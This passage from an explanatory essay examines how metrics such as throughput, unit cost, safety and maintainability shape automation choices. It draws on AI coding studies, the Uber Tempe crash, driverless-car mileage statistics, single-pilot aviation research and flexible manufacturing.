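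The measures of quality were mostly steady. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Both measures could miss defects that take months to appear. A merge rate is also less informative when the review that decides what to merge has changed.

The company judged its progress by the number of pull requests merged, which did not show how much review had changed. The volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

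The company was unusually favourable to AI, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects, so its experience may not be typical. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that the human review rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests made with AI than for others. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, which suggests that who submits the work may matter more than whether AI wrote it. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for both kinds of pull request. Reviewers may have paid less attention, or the code may have become longer without needing more discussion.

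*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked the work through later stages, up to the release of software. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active user in the same calendar week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, produced about 17.3 times as many lines of code. The multiple was 2.8 for commits, 2.5 for pull requests, 1.5 for the number of projects they worked on and 1.3 for releases. The same tools could therefore appear to raise output by 30% or by more than 1,600%, depending on which step a manager counted.

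The explanation that Demirer and colleagues favour is that human work limits the later steps. They model software as a chain in which each step combines the output of the previous one with human effort, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two. A low elasticity means that extra machine output is a poor replacement for missing human effort. To illustrate this with a single step, suppose machine output *X* and human effort *H* have equal weight. The result *Y* then satisfies

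*Y*⁻³ = ½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³

If *X* and *H* both start at 1, so does *Y*. Raising *X* to 2.8 while *H* stays at 1 raises *Y* to only about 1.24, and no further increase in machine output can raise it above about 1.26. The equal weights are only illustrative, but a ceiling exists whatever the weights.

This study has limits too. The developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI, the measures of quality are indirect, and the data leave out most software that companies write for internal use. A release can contain one improvement or fifty, so a count of releases may understate what users gain. The researchers examined four large app marketplaces and found more new apps but no increase in their total use within three months of launch. They couldn't tell whether the extra apps were poor or people hadn't discovered them yet.

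The two studies are compatible. He and colleagues found a large rise in pull requests, an intermediate step, at one company but had no data on releases there. If the pattern on GitHub also held there, a doubling of pull requests would have produced a much smaller increase in finished software.

### A queue for review

Another invented example shows why a rise in output puts pressure on review. A software team writes 100 changes a week. Its reviewers spend 30 minutes on each and have 60 hours a week, so they can review up to 120. The team then adopts AI tools and writes 209 changes a week. If review capacity stays the same, the queue grows by 89 changes a week. After ten weeks, 890 are waiting, and a new change will wait more than seven weeks for review.

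Throughput has more than doubled if the team counts changes when developers write them, and by that measure there is no problem to solve. But merged changes have risen only from 100 to 120. The team has four ways to deal with the queue. Suppose the developers and their tools cost $40,000 a week and reviewers cost $100 an hour.

| Response | Changes merged a week | Share a person reads | Minutes per review | Cost per merged change |
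|---|---|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | 209 | 100% | 30 | $241 |
| Faster reviews | 209 | 100% | 17 | $220 |
| Fewer reviews | 209 | 57% | 30 | $220 |
| Slower production | 120 | 100% | 30 | $383 |

Hiring more reviewers, reviewing faster and reviewing fewer changes all score equally well on merged throughput. Hiring scores worse on unit cost, which includes reviewers' pay but not the loss from errors they might catch. The other two score the same on unit cost. A rule that a person must read every change would settle the choice between them in favour of faster, 17-minute reviews, even if hurried reviewers miss more errors.

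Slower production does badly on both metrics. Its cost per change assumes that the team keeps paying all of its developers. If the team could cut developer costs in proportion to output, the unit cost would be $241, the same as with more reviewers, but throughput would still be lower. A team that judged itself by how long a change waits would find slower production more attractive.

A team minimizing unit cost also has no reason to stop at a review rate of 57%. With no human review, the team saves the reviewers' $6,000 a week and the cost per merged change falls to $191. Only a constraint, or counting the cost of errors, could justify keeping the reviewers.

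The company that He and colleagues studied combined several of these responses. It had more reviewers, but not enough to match the volume. The typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while the number of reviews with comments stayed the same. More changes also skipped human review, often with an automated reviewer in its place. Production did not slow down, as would be expected given the target of doubling it.

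The delays followed the same pattern. He and colleagues measured the time within which the company finished 90% of its merged pull requests. It peaked at about 66 hours, then fell in 2026 because fewer changes had to wait for a person. For pull requests with a substantive human review, the figure was still around 73 hours, compared with about 63 before the surge.

### So-so automation and taxes

A machine's unit cost may be only slightly lower than a worker's. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it is just good enough for firms to adopt but hardly more productive than the workers it replaces. In their account, automation reduces the demand for labour by taking over tasks, but may also increase it by making production cheaper, which lets firms expand and hire for other tasks. When the productivity gain is small, this new hiring does little to offset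 the lost work.

Suppose a caseworker in the claims office checks one document per claim for $1.00, and software could do it for $0.98. An office that minimises unit cost would replace the caseworkers and save $2,000 a year on its 100,000 claims. If each wrong decision loses $400, five extra errors a year would cancel the saving. If the software did the check for $0.10, cancelling the saving would take 225 extra errors a year. Leaving errors out of the metric is therefore most likely to cause a bad choice when the automation is only slightly cheaper than the caseworker.

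Taxes can make a so-so machine look better than it is. Suppose instead that the software costs $1.10 per check before tax and the caseworker $1.00. Without taxes, the office would keep the caseworker. If the government adds 25% to the cost of labour but only 5% to the cost of software, the office pays $1.25 for the caseworker's check and about $1.16 for the software's. The office automates and saves nine cents per check, although the software uses ten cents more of labour, equipment and energy. The ten cents excludes tax because tax is money transferred to the government and isn't used up in doing the check.

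Acemoglu, Restrepo and Andrea Manera argued in 2020 that the US tax system favours capital over labour in this way and encourages too much automation. The gap varies between countries and over time, and a tax on labour may pay for pensions or health care that the worker values. A designer who compares recorded costs has no reason to consider any of this.

The gap also affects human review, and the effect grows with oversight's share of a system's running cost. Design C costs the claims office $6 more per claim than B, so the office prefers C only if it counts a loss of more than $200 per wrong decision. Suppose the whole $6 is spent on employing reviewers, with $4.80 going to pay and $1.20 to tax. Without the tax, the threshold would be $160. If the true loss were $180, even an office that counted all of it would choose B, although C's reviewers would prevent losses worth more than the resources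 they required.

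## Safety and reliability

Throughput and unit cost do not measure the harm that errors cause, so an organisation concerned about harm may want to compare designs by their safety instead. Safety is different from reliability. A reliable system consistently does what its designers specified, while a safe system does not cause harm. A test car that keeps shutting itself down in the garage is unreliable, but it hurts nobody.

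On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains how the car's emergency braking worked. When avoiding a collision required braking harder than about 0.7 g (seven-tenths of the acceleration due to gravity), the software first waited one second. During that second, it checked the hazard again, and the operator in the driver's seat could take over. It then braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

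In Tempe, the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, waited one second as designed, and sounded the alert with 0.2 seconds left. It reported no fault during the trip, and the braking followed its specification. But the software variously labelled the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, never as a pedestrian, and its designers had not provided for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

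Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. A test team can count false alarms every week, but it may never see an emergency in which a one-second delay kills somebody. Safety is hard to use as a metric because such emergencies are so rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system handles *n* cases without a serious failure. Each case has the same small probability *p* of failing, and one failure does not make another more likely. The probability of a clean record is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, set this probability to 5%:

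(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a system handles *n* cases with no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time. A record of 3,000 cases with no failures therefore shows only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

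Suppose a wrong refusal in the claims office occasionally causes a claimant to lose her home, and the managers will accept this at most once in 50,000 claims, or twice a year. They try a new design on 3,000 claims, which takes seven and a half working days, and nobody loses a home. The result rules out rates above 1 in 1,000, but a rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean 100 lost homes a year. A design with ten times the acceptable rate would have a 55% chance of passing the same trial.

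The office would need 150,000 clean claims, or eighteen months of work, to show that the rate is acceptable. If one claimant lost her home during the trial, the 3 in the formula would rise to about 4.7, and the office would need about 237,000 claims. Ordinary errors are much easier to measure. Design B would decide about 150 of the same 3,000 claims wrongly, which is enough to estimate its 5% error rate to within about a percentage point.

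The assumptions that *p* is constant and that failures are independent may not hold in practice, which further limits what a record can show. A software update may change *p*, so a record from before the update is weaker evidence about the system after it. Failures may also come in groups, since one badly written rule can affect a thousand similar claims on the same day.

### How many miles show that a car is safe

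In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the American research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Human drivers set a demanding standard because they travel so far between fatal crashes. RAND testified that the US rates for 2015 were 1.12 deaths and 78 injuries per 100 million miles.

Kalra and Paddock used a slightly earlier rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) calculates that 100 cars driving day and night would need more than twelve years to cover this distance, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks.

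The safety metric becomes informative quickly only after a company has put thousands of cars on the road, which is too late to help anyone decide whether to put them there. RAND said that regulators would have to estimate safety in other ways at first, and that widespread deployment would be the true test. The NTSB was less willing to learn from deployment. It told the US Department of Transportation that manufacturers' road tests cannot demonstrate safety, and that somebody should define what counts as safe before the pilot projects begin.

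Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers takes even more driving. If its true death rate were 20% lower, it would have to drive an estimated 5 or 6 billion miles, based on a standard bell-curve approximation, before the difference stood out from chance. Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disputes such estimates, arguing that bell-curve models are inaccurate when crashes are few. His objection does not apply to the 275 million mile figure, because the rule of three comes from the exact probability of seeing no deaths.

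Deaths are too rare to measure quickly, so an analyst can instead count injuries, which are about seventy times as common. Fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that an automated car matches the human injury rate. But injuries are only a proxy for deaths, since a car might avoid most minor collisions and still handle some rare and deadly situation badly.

The latest crash data for a driverless fleet come from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which reports about 271 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number it would expect if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas. The last two columns below are approximate figures derived from its published percentages.

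| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 357 | 435 | 78 |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,026 | 185 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the result in the first row. With three recorded crashes, the 95% upper bound on the expected number is about eight, still far below 58. The distance is also close to RAND's 275 million miles, but that distance is enough to answer the question about deaths only if none occurred, and Waymo's comparison combines deaths with serious injuries.

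The larger doubt is whether the comparison is fair. Waymo produced these figures itself, and Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caution that its cars keep to urban roads the company has already mapped. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than among human drivers, but a higher rate than among human drivers in Austin. This reduction is not directly comparable with Waymo's, because the institute counted a different kind of crash over an earlier period.

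These results are good evidence that driverless cars can have fewer crashes than cars driven by people, but they do not measure what human oversight would add. Measuring that would require comparing Waymo's cars with the same cars carrying an attentive operator. The operator might improve safety a lot or a little, or even reduce it.

### Miles per disengagement

A car still in development has not driven enough miles or had enough crashes for such a comparison. Developers have therefore used miles per disengagement, the distance driven divided by the number of times the automation gave up control or the operator took it. Disengagements are common in an immature system, so a developer can calculate this within weeks.

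Let *h* be the number of dangerous mistakes the software makes per mile, *d* the share of them in which the operator steps in, and *u* the number of unnecessary takeovers per mile. Then

miles per disengagement = 1 / (*hd* + *u*)

uncorrected mistakes per mile = *h*(1 − *d*)

Better software lowers *h*, which improves both numbers. A less attentive operator lowers *d*, which improves the first number and worsens the second. In this invented example, three test programmes each drive 100,000 miles with no unnecessary takeovers:

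| | Original programme | Better software | Less attentive operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous mistakes | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Share in which the operator steps in | 90% | 90% | 45% |
| Disengagements | 90 | 45 | 45 |
| Miles per disengagement | 1,111 | 2,222 | 2,222 |
| Uncorrected mistakes | 10 | 5 | 55 |

A manager who saw only the fourth row would rate both of the later programmes equally highly. The claims office would have the same problem if it judged its software by how rarely caseworkers overturned a decision.

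Instructions to operators also affect the number of disengagements. According to the NTSB, Uber expected the operators in its test cars to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not just because the software had misclassified something or made another error. Such a rule can be sound, because a developer learns little about how software recovers from mistakes if the operator always takes over first. But the rule would raise miles per disengagement without any change to the software, and it leaves the operator less time to act.

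Developers can partly correct the count of human takeovers by analysing what the car would have done if the person had not intervened, as Kalra and Paddock describe, and excluding the unnecessary takeovers. Mistakes in which nobody intervened are harder to count. Developers would have to search the recordings for near misses, and those who want a good score have little reason to pay for that.

### From two operators to one in Tempe

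Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, ready to take over, and the other sat alongside with a laptop and noted unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made note-taking simpler and gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. It told the NTSB that this was an operational decision that allowed it to run more test vehicles. With one operator per car instead of two, the same number of operators can run up to twice as many cars at once. The change therefore improves test miles per employee, whatever its effect on safety. Fortune (2019) noted that other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two operators per car.

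The NTSB concluded that the change had removed a layer of protection. The second person could have spotted a hazard, and their presence reminded the first of her job and presumably made it harder for her to watch television. The operator in Tempe was streaming a show on her phone for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, and she looked up about one second before the impact. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and the NTSB thought she could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

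Uber could have discovered the problem earlier. A camera in each car recorded the operator, and Uber had good reason to check the recordings because attention is known to fade when a machine seldom needs correcting. Supervisors rarely checked them, and usually only after someone had reported a violation. Even these few checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained the other nine. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of the operator in the crash. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

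Uber's test cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles if every trip covered the full loop, so it may have seemed well proven. By the rule of three, even that many miles without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 540 per 100 million miles, a limit nearly 500 times the rate for human drivers. With a limit that high, the record could not have shown that one operator was enough.

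Uber had also weakened the automatic protections that might have made up for an inattentive operator. The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off in autonomous mode because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements and found that its braking would have avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the others. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and was assessing its own product, but tests by an independent British research centre gave results consistent with Volvo's. With this system off and Uber's own braking suppressed, the main safeguard in an emergency was the operator, who worked alone because Uber had recently reduced the number of people in the car from two to one.

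The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The board's findings do not mention a target for interventions, but The New York Times reported soon after the crash that Uber was struggling to meet a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona. If the report is right, managers had a reason to want fewer interventions, but it does not follow that the target led Uber to remove the second person or caused the operator to look at her phone. The recorded motive for removing the second person was to run more cars. The Tempe crash is therefore better evidence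 that a goal of running more cars can reduce human oversight than that an intervention target did so.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and added a camera system that alerted the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also dropped the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. The tests were much smaller, on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

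### Fewer pilots, with safety as a constraint

Uber was free to go from two people to one without first proving that the change was safe, whereas safety constrains European airlines' choice of crew. EU rules require two pilots on jet airliners, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will consider a smaller crew only if it is at least as safe as a crew of two.

Aircraft manufacturers approached EASA with two ideas. In "extended minimum-crew operations", one pilot would fly alone during the cruise while the other slept. In "single-pilot operations", one pilot would fly alone for the entire flight. EASA commissioned a study of both, citing potential gains in safety and efficiency and the industry's needs.

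The first idea aims to cut costs by reducing the number of pilots on long-haul flights, but the savings are uncertain. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) expected no economic benefit unless regulators also extended the hours that pilots may work, and found no sign that they would. Airlines would also have to pay for training, and manufacturers would have to develop new equipment.

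Fatal airline accidents are far too rare for a direct comparison of crews, so the researchers examined what the second pilot does in a series of situations and what could replace each contribution. They drew on earlier studies, interviews, a large survey of pilots and two experiments in realistic flight simulators.

Several of the gaps left when one pilot rests and the other flies alone were hard to fill. A second pilot can notice when a colleague becomes subtly incapacitated, which took about 90 seconds on average in one simulation study. No single instrument could detect every form of incapacitation. A lone pilot also has no one to catch mistakes. In one experiment, a pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected the choice only after the resting pilot returned. A pilot who has just woken may think poorly for up to 35 minutes, but if the cabin suddenly loses pressure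 at 35,000 feet, he has perhaps 15 seconds to wake up, understand the danger and put on a mask. The pilot at the controls would also have to stay strapped in for up to two and a half hours, while healthy pilots take a toilet break about every two hours on average.

One of the experiments gave more favourable results. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had needed to cut short a period with one pilot flying alone, and the researchers saw no effect of recent waking on performance. But the experiment had few participants, and in the shortened periods the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began.

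Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety for the first idea. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025), EASA concluded the same about one-pilot crews in today's cockpits, and said it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead. This is a weaker claim than saying such flights are more dangerous. Safety was hard to assess partly because manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, so nobody could judge how well those systems would work.

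If an airline simply minimised cost, a risk that nobody had estimated would add nothing to the figures, and the smaller crew would look cheaper. Under EASA's constraint, the missing estimate counts against the smaller crew, which gives a manufacturer that wants approval a reason to disclose more.

Pilots' organisations welcomed the result. In a statement carried by Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, the European Cockpit Association called it "not a final verdict" but a reminder not to compromise safety for commercial convenience. The international pilots' federation IFALPA went further and argued that automation cannot replace a pilot without a loss of safety. The study does not establish that for all future technology, and pilots also have jobs at stake. AFM.aero's *European Regulator Halts Single-Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology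 Concerns* (2025) reported that Airbus was expected to continue its research. Before the study came out, Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025) reported that EASA had moved its decision on smaller crews from 2027 to 2030.

Such a constraint can also block a safer design. If regulators had required 275 million miles without a death before allowing any driverless cars, Waymo could hardly have started. By Waymo's own figures, human drivers would have had 55 more crashes causing serious injury or death over the same distance. The risk of rejecting a safer design is smaller in aviation, because two-pilot airliners are already very safe and leave less room for improvement than ordinary driving.

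## Maintainability and adaptability

Maintainability is how quickly and cheaply people can repair a system or keep it in working order. Adaptability is how quickly and cheaply they can change it to do different work. Even a fast, cheap and safe system needs both, because it will sometimes break down and its owner will eventually want it to do something its designers did not plan for. Both matter mainly after the purchase, so buyers can easily overlook them when comparing designs.

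### Repair time and availability

Engineers often measure maintainability by the mean time to repair, which is the average time from a breakdown until the system works again. It includes noticing the fault and finding its cause as well as fixing it. Together with the mean time between failures, the average time the system runs before it breaks down, it determines availability, the share of time that the system is working:

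availability = time between failures / (time between failures + time to repair)

A machine that runs for 99 hours between failures and takes one hour to repair has an availability of 99%. *Machine Tool Service for Mass-Production Machining Systems* (Fujishima, Hoshi and colleagues, 2018) explains that mass producers often divide the work among machines in series, so one breakdown affects the whole line. If twenty of these machines fail independently, with no stock of parts between them, the line runs only 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, of the time. Halving the repair time raises this to about 90%, the same as doubling the time between failures. A buyer who asks only how often the machines fail will overlook the benefit of faster repairs.

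The harm from a breakdown depends on spare capacity as well as availability. Suppose every design in the claims office breaks down once in 400 working hours, or about every ten weeks. Design B takes 24 hours to repair, so its availability is 94.3%, while D takes six hours and reaches 98.5%. A fault in B leaves 1,200 claims waiting after three working days, but B can clear them in about half an hour once it is running again. A is down for only an hour, but its staff have no spare capacity, so the 50 delayed claims remain until somebody works overtime.

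Availability also leaves out faults that do not stop the system. If B begins to misread a new kind of payslip, it still counts as available because it keeps deciding claims, and nobody can start the repair until somebody notices the fault.

### Fixed, programmable and flexible automation

The usual measure of adaptability is the time and money needed for a changeover, the switch from one kind of work to another. Fixed automation, also called hard automation, uses machinery built for a particular product. Kemelhor, an engineer who helped automate Ford's River Rouge engine plant in the 1950s, recalls that it produced 3,000 V8 engines a day. Switching to an engine with a different layout would have required three to six months of retooling.

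Programmable automation can do different work when somebody loads a new program and resets the tools, usually between batches. Flexible automation switches between products with little or no interruption. Jang's *The operation and evaluation of flexible manufacturing systems* describes a flexible manufacturing system as machining centres and workstations linked by automatic handling equipment, all under computer control. Such a system is meant to automate the production of many different parts, each in quantities too small to justify a mass-production line.

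Which kind is cheapest depends on how many parts the factory makes between changeovers. In this invented example, the more adaptable machines cost more to run:

| | Fixed | Programmable | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a changeover | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $10 |
| Further cost per part | $2 | $4 | $5 |
| Total per part, run of 100 | $10,002 | $14 | $5.10 |
| Total per part, run of 10,000 | $102 | $4.10 | $5.00 |
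| Total per part, run of 1,000,000 | $3 | $4.00 | $5.00 |

A manager who expects to make a million identical parts should buy the fixed line. But if customers want something else after 10,000 parts, the fixed line turns out to be by far the most expensive of the three.

The same reasoning puts a dollar value on design D's main advantage, its speed in adopting new rules, which the earlier calculation of full cost left out. Suppose a new benefit rule takes effect on the day the government announces it and changes the right answer for 10% of claims. The office decides those claims wrongly until it adopts the rule. With design B, adoption takes 80 working days, during which the office receives 32,000 claims and makes 3,200 extra wrong decisions. At $400 each, they add $12.80 to the full cost of each of the year's 100,000 claims. With design D, adoption takes two days and adds $0.32.

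| Rule changes a year | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $42.00 | $22.00 | $16.00 | $21.00 |
| One | $42.80 | $34.80 | $20.80 | $21.32 |
| Two | $43.60 | $47.60 | $25.60 | $21.64 |

With one change a year, C is still slightly cheaper than D. With two changes, D has the lowest full cost, and B costs more than having staff decide everything. B's unit cost is still $2 in both cases.

### Why investment appraisals undervalue both

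Factory managers faced this problem in the 1980s, when they tried to justify computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM), in which computers direct and monitor production. In a 1986 article, "Must CIM Be Justified by Faith Alone?", the accounting scholar Robert Kaplan argued that firms should keep discounting future cash flows but apply the method better.

Discounting converts future money into its value today. At a rate of 15%, a dollar due in one year counts as 87 cents and a dollar due in five years as about 50 cents. The net present value of an investment is its discounted savings minus its discounted costs, and a firm should normally invest only if the result is positive. Suppose a manufacturer is choosing between two lines:

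| | Fixed line | Flexible line |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $6m | $8m |
| Saving per year | $2m | $2m |
| Useful life | 5 years | 10 years |
| Cost of continuing after year five | $6m for a new line | $0.5m for changes |
| Net present value over five years | +$0.7m | −$1.3m |
| Net present value over ten years | +$1.1m | +$1.8m |

The five-year calculation leaves out the $0.5m of changes, because they only benefit later years. It also leaves out everything the flexible line does in those years, so the fixed line looks better. Over ten years, the flexible line costs $2m more at the start but saves $5.5m in year five, which is worth $2.7m today. It remains the better choice unless the changes cost more than about $2m.

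*Management Accounting in the Future Manufacturing Environment*, an appendix to a report from the US National Academies, criticises firms for ignoring savings beyond a cutoff, sometimes of only one or two years. It also criticises them for counting mainly the savings that are easy to quantify, in labour, materials and energy, although computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM) equipment can also improve quality, reduce stock and floor space, shorten lead times and accommodate new generations of products.

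A further criticism is that firms assumed they would keep the same business without the new equipment, although competitors might adopt it and take their customers. If the annual cash flow of the manufacturer in the example would fall by a further $0.2m each year without the investment, each line is worth $1.8m more over five years. The flexible line then becomes worth buying even over that period, but it still ranks behind the fixed one. Correcting the assumption favours flexible equipment over fixed only if competitors would win customers by offering new products.

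An appraisal can leave out maintainability because its savings forecast is based on an assumed running time. Suppose the fixed line's savings of $2m a year depend on it running 90% of the time, but slow repairs hold it to 82%. If savings fall in proportion, the line's five-year net present value drops from $0.7m to about $0.1m.

The way firms assign overheads can also make cutting labour look better than it is. The appendix describes companies that spread factory costs over products in proportion to direct labour, even where labour was 5% of total cost or less. In highly automated plants, the overhead charge could reach 1,000% to 2,000% of the labour cost. At 1,000%, a product that needs one hour of labour at $20 is also charged $200 of overhead. Removing that hour cuts the product's recorded cost by $220, but the firm saves only $20 because the overhead moves to other products. A manager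 who relies on the recorded cost therefore has a reason to remove an inspector or repairer even when their work is worth far more than their wages.

These problems come from what firms put into the calculation. Hodder and Riggs (1985), in *Pitfalls in evaluating risky projects*, argue that discounting is not inherently biased against long-term investment if managers set realistic hurdle rates (the returns they require) and examine their assumptions. At a 25% rate, neither line in the example would be worth buying over either period. A 1987 article, as summarized on the Management And Accounting Web, also keeps the discounting method but adds intangible benefits such as flexibility to the calculation.

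It is less clear how common the mistakes were. *The misapplication of capital investment appraisal techniques* notes that earlier claims rested on anecdotes or a few companies, but its own survey suggests that many British firms did misapply the method. A short horizon may also be a crude defence against optimistic forecasts. The value of flexibility is easy to exaggerate, since a firm gains nothing from a machine's ability to make products it will never produce.

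### Flexible machines in Japan and the United States

Many American firms did buy flexible machines and then make little use of the flexibility. Ramchandran Jaikumar of Harvard Business School studied 35 flexible manufacturing systems in the United States and 60 in Japan, and published the comparison in 1986. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Seiko shows that time is money* reports his averages:

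| | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Different parts made per system | 10 | 93 |
| New products a year | 1 | 22 |
| Capacity used | 52% | 84% |

The machines were similar and did similar work, so Jaikumar attributed the difference to management. One heavy-equipment maker in the American Midwest produced eight different parts a year on its system. Productivity had risen because the machines spent less time idle between parts, but the managers discouraged workers from making changes and ran the system much like a mass-production line.

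A manager judged on output of existing parts may have reason to discourage changes, since each one risks an interruption. But the Japanese systems made many more kinds of parts and also used more of their capacity, which is evidence against a simple trade-off between variety and output. The averages do not show how much of the gap came from differences in what the firms sold, or whether any particular metric caused it. Jaikumar's explanation was broader. He thought the Japanese, unlike the Americans, had understood that managers now needed to encourage experimentation and innovation.

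*The Second Century*, a book on making products to order, attributes a factory's flexibility more to how it organises work than to its robots and computers. It argues that Western manufacturers copied the parts of Toyota's production system that helped them cut costs, and concentrated on reducing the number of people in assembly, the main element in the metric of labour productivity.

### Tesla's Model 3 line

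Tesla expected a highly automated factory, with robots even in final assembly, to lower the cost of its Model 3 car. According to Gardner Web's *Tesla Dials Back on Factory Automation*, costs rose instead as the company struggled to meet its production targets. Tesla had hoped to build 5,000 cars a week in 2018 but had not reached half that rate by the time IMD's business-school commentary *Tesla's problem* appeared that year.

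In April 2018, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, admitted that the company had relied too heavily on robots and was turning back to people (Korosec, 2018, *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits ‘Humans Are Underrated’*). Tesla had already discarded what he called a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts". Less than a year earlier, he had boasted that programming robots to build cars quickly was giving Tesla an advantage over established carmakers, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3*.

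IMD argues that the drive for full automation had overlooked adaptability. This is plausible because a factory launching a new car keeps finding steps that do not work as planned. A worker can start fitting a part differently the same afternoon, while engineers may have to reprogram a robot or move a conveyor. But Musk's admission does not show whether the machines were hard to adapt or simply did not work well. It also concerns only one product launch, so it is weak evidence about an established production line. IMD's more general claim, that people adapt far better than AI, dates from 2018 and needs new evidence for each kind of work.

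### The maintainability of AI-written code

In software, a changeover means editing code. Developers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now but make later changes harder. AI tools let developers produce much more code, so even a small effect on how easy that code is to change could matter a great deal.

In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested whether code written with an AI assistant is harder for other developers to extend. Of the 151 participants, 95% were professional developers. In the first phase, 76 people added a feature to a web application, about half of them with an AI assistant, which cut the median time by 30.7%. In the second, 75 new people each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI. The researchers found no significant difference between the AI-assisted and unassisted solutions in how long this took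 or in the quality of the resulting code.

The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but only a 17% chance of detecting a difference of one-fifth. The AI group in the first phase consisted of developers who preferred working with AI, so the two sets of solutions differed in who wrote them as well as in how they were written. The work took place in late 2024, before agents that write whole features on their own were common.

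*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) followed entire projects and found more worrying signs. The study matched 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar projects that had not, and compared how the two groups changed over the same months. In the first month after adoption, developers added three to five times as many lines of code, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from software that checks code for likely problems rose by 30% and code complexity rose by 42%, and both increases persisted.

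Much of that increase came from having more code. Adjusting for project size eliminated the effect on warnings and reduced the effect on complexity to about 9%. A bigger program is still harder to maintain, but this is a different problem from AI writing worse code line by line.

The study also estimates that doubling complexity cuts the lines added in the next month by 64.5%, but this appears to be an arithmetic error. The model relates the logarithms of complexity and lines added with a coefficient of −0.718, so doubling complexity multiplies the lines added by 2^−0.718, or about 0.61, a fall of 39%. By the same formula, the observed 42% rise in complexity would reduce the lines added by about 22%. He, Miller and colleagues doubt that technical debt fully explains why the gains faded, and suggest that some developers became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it.

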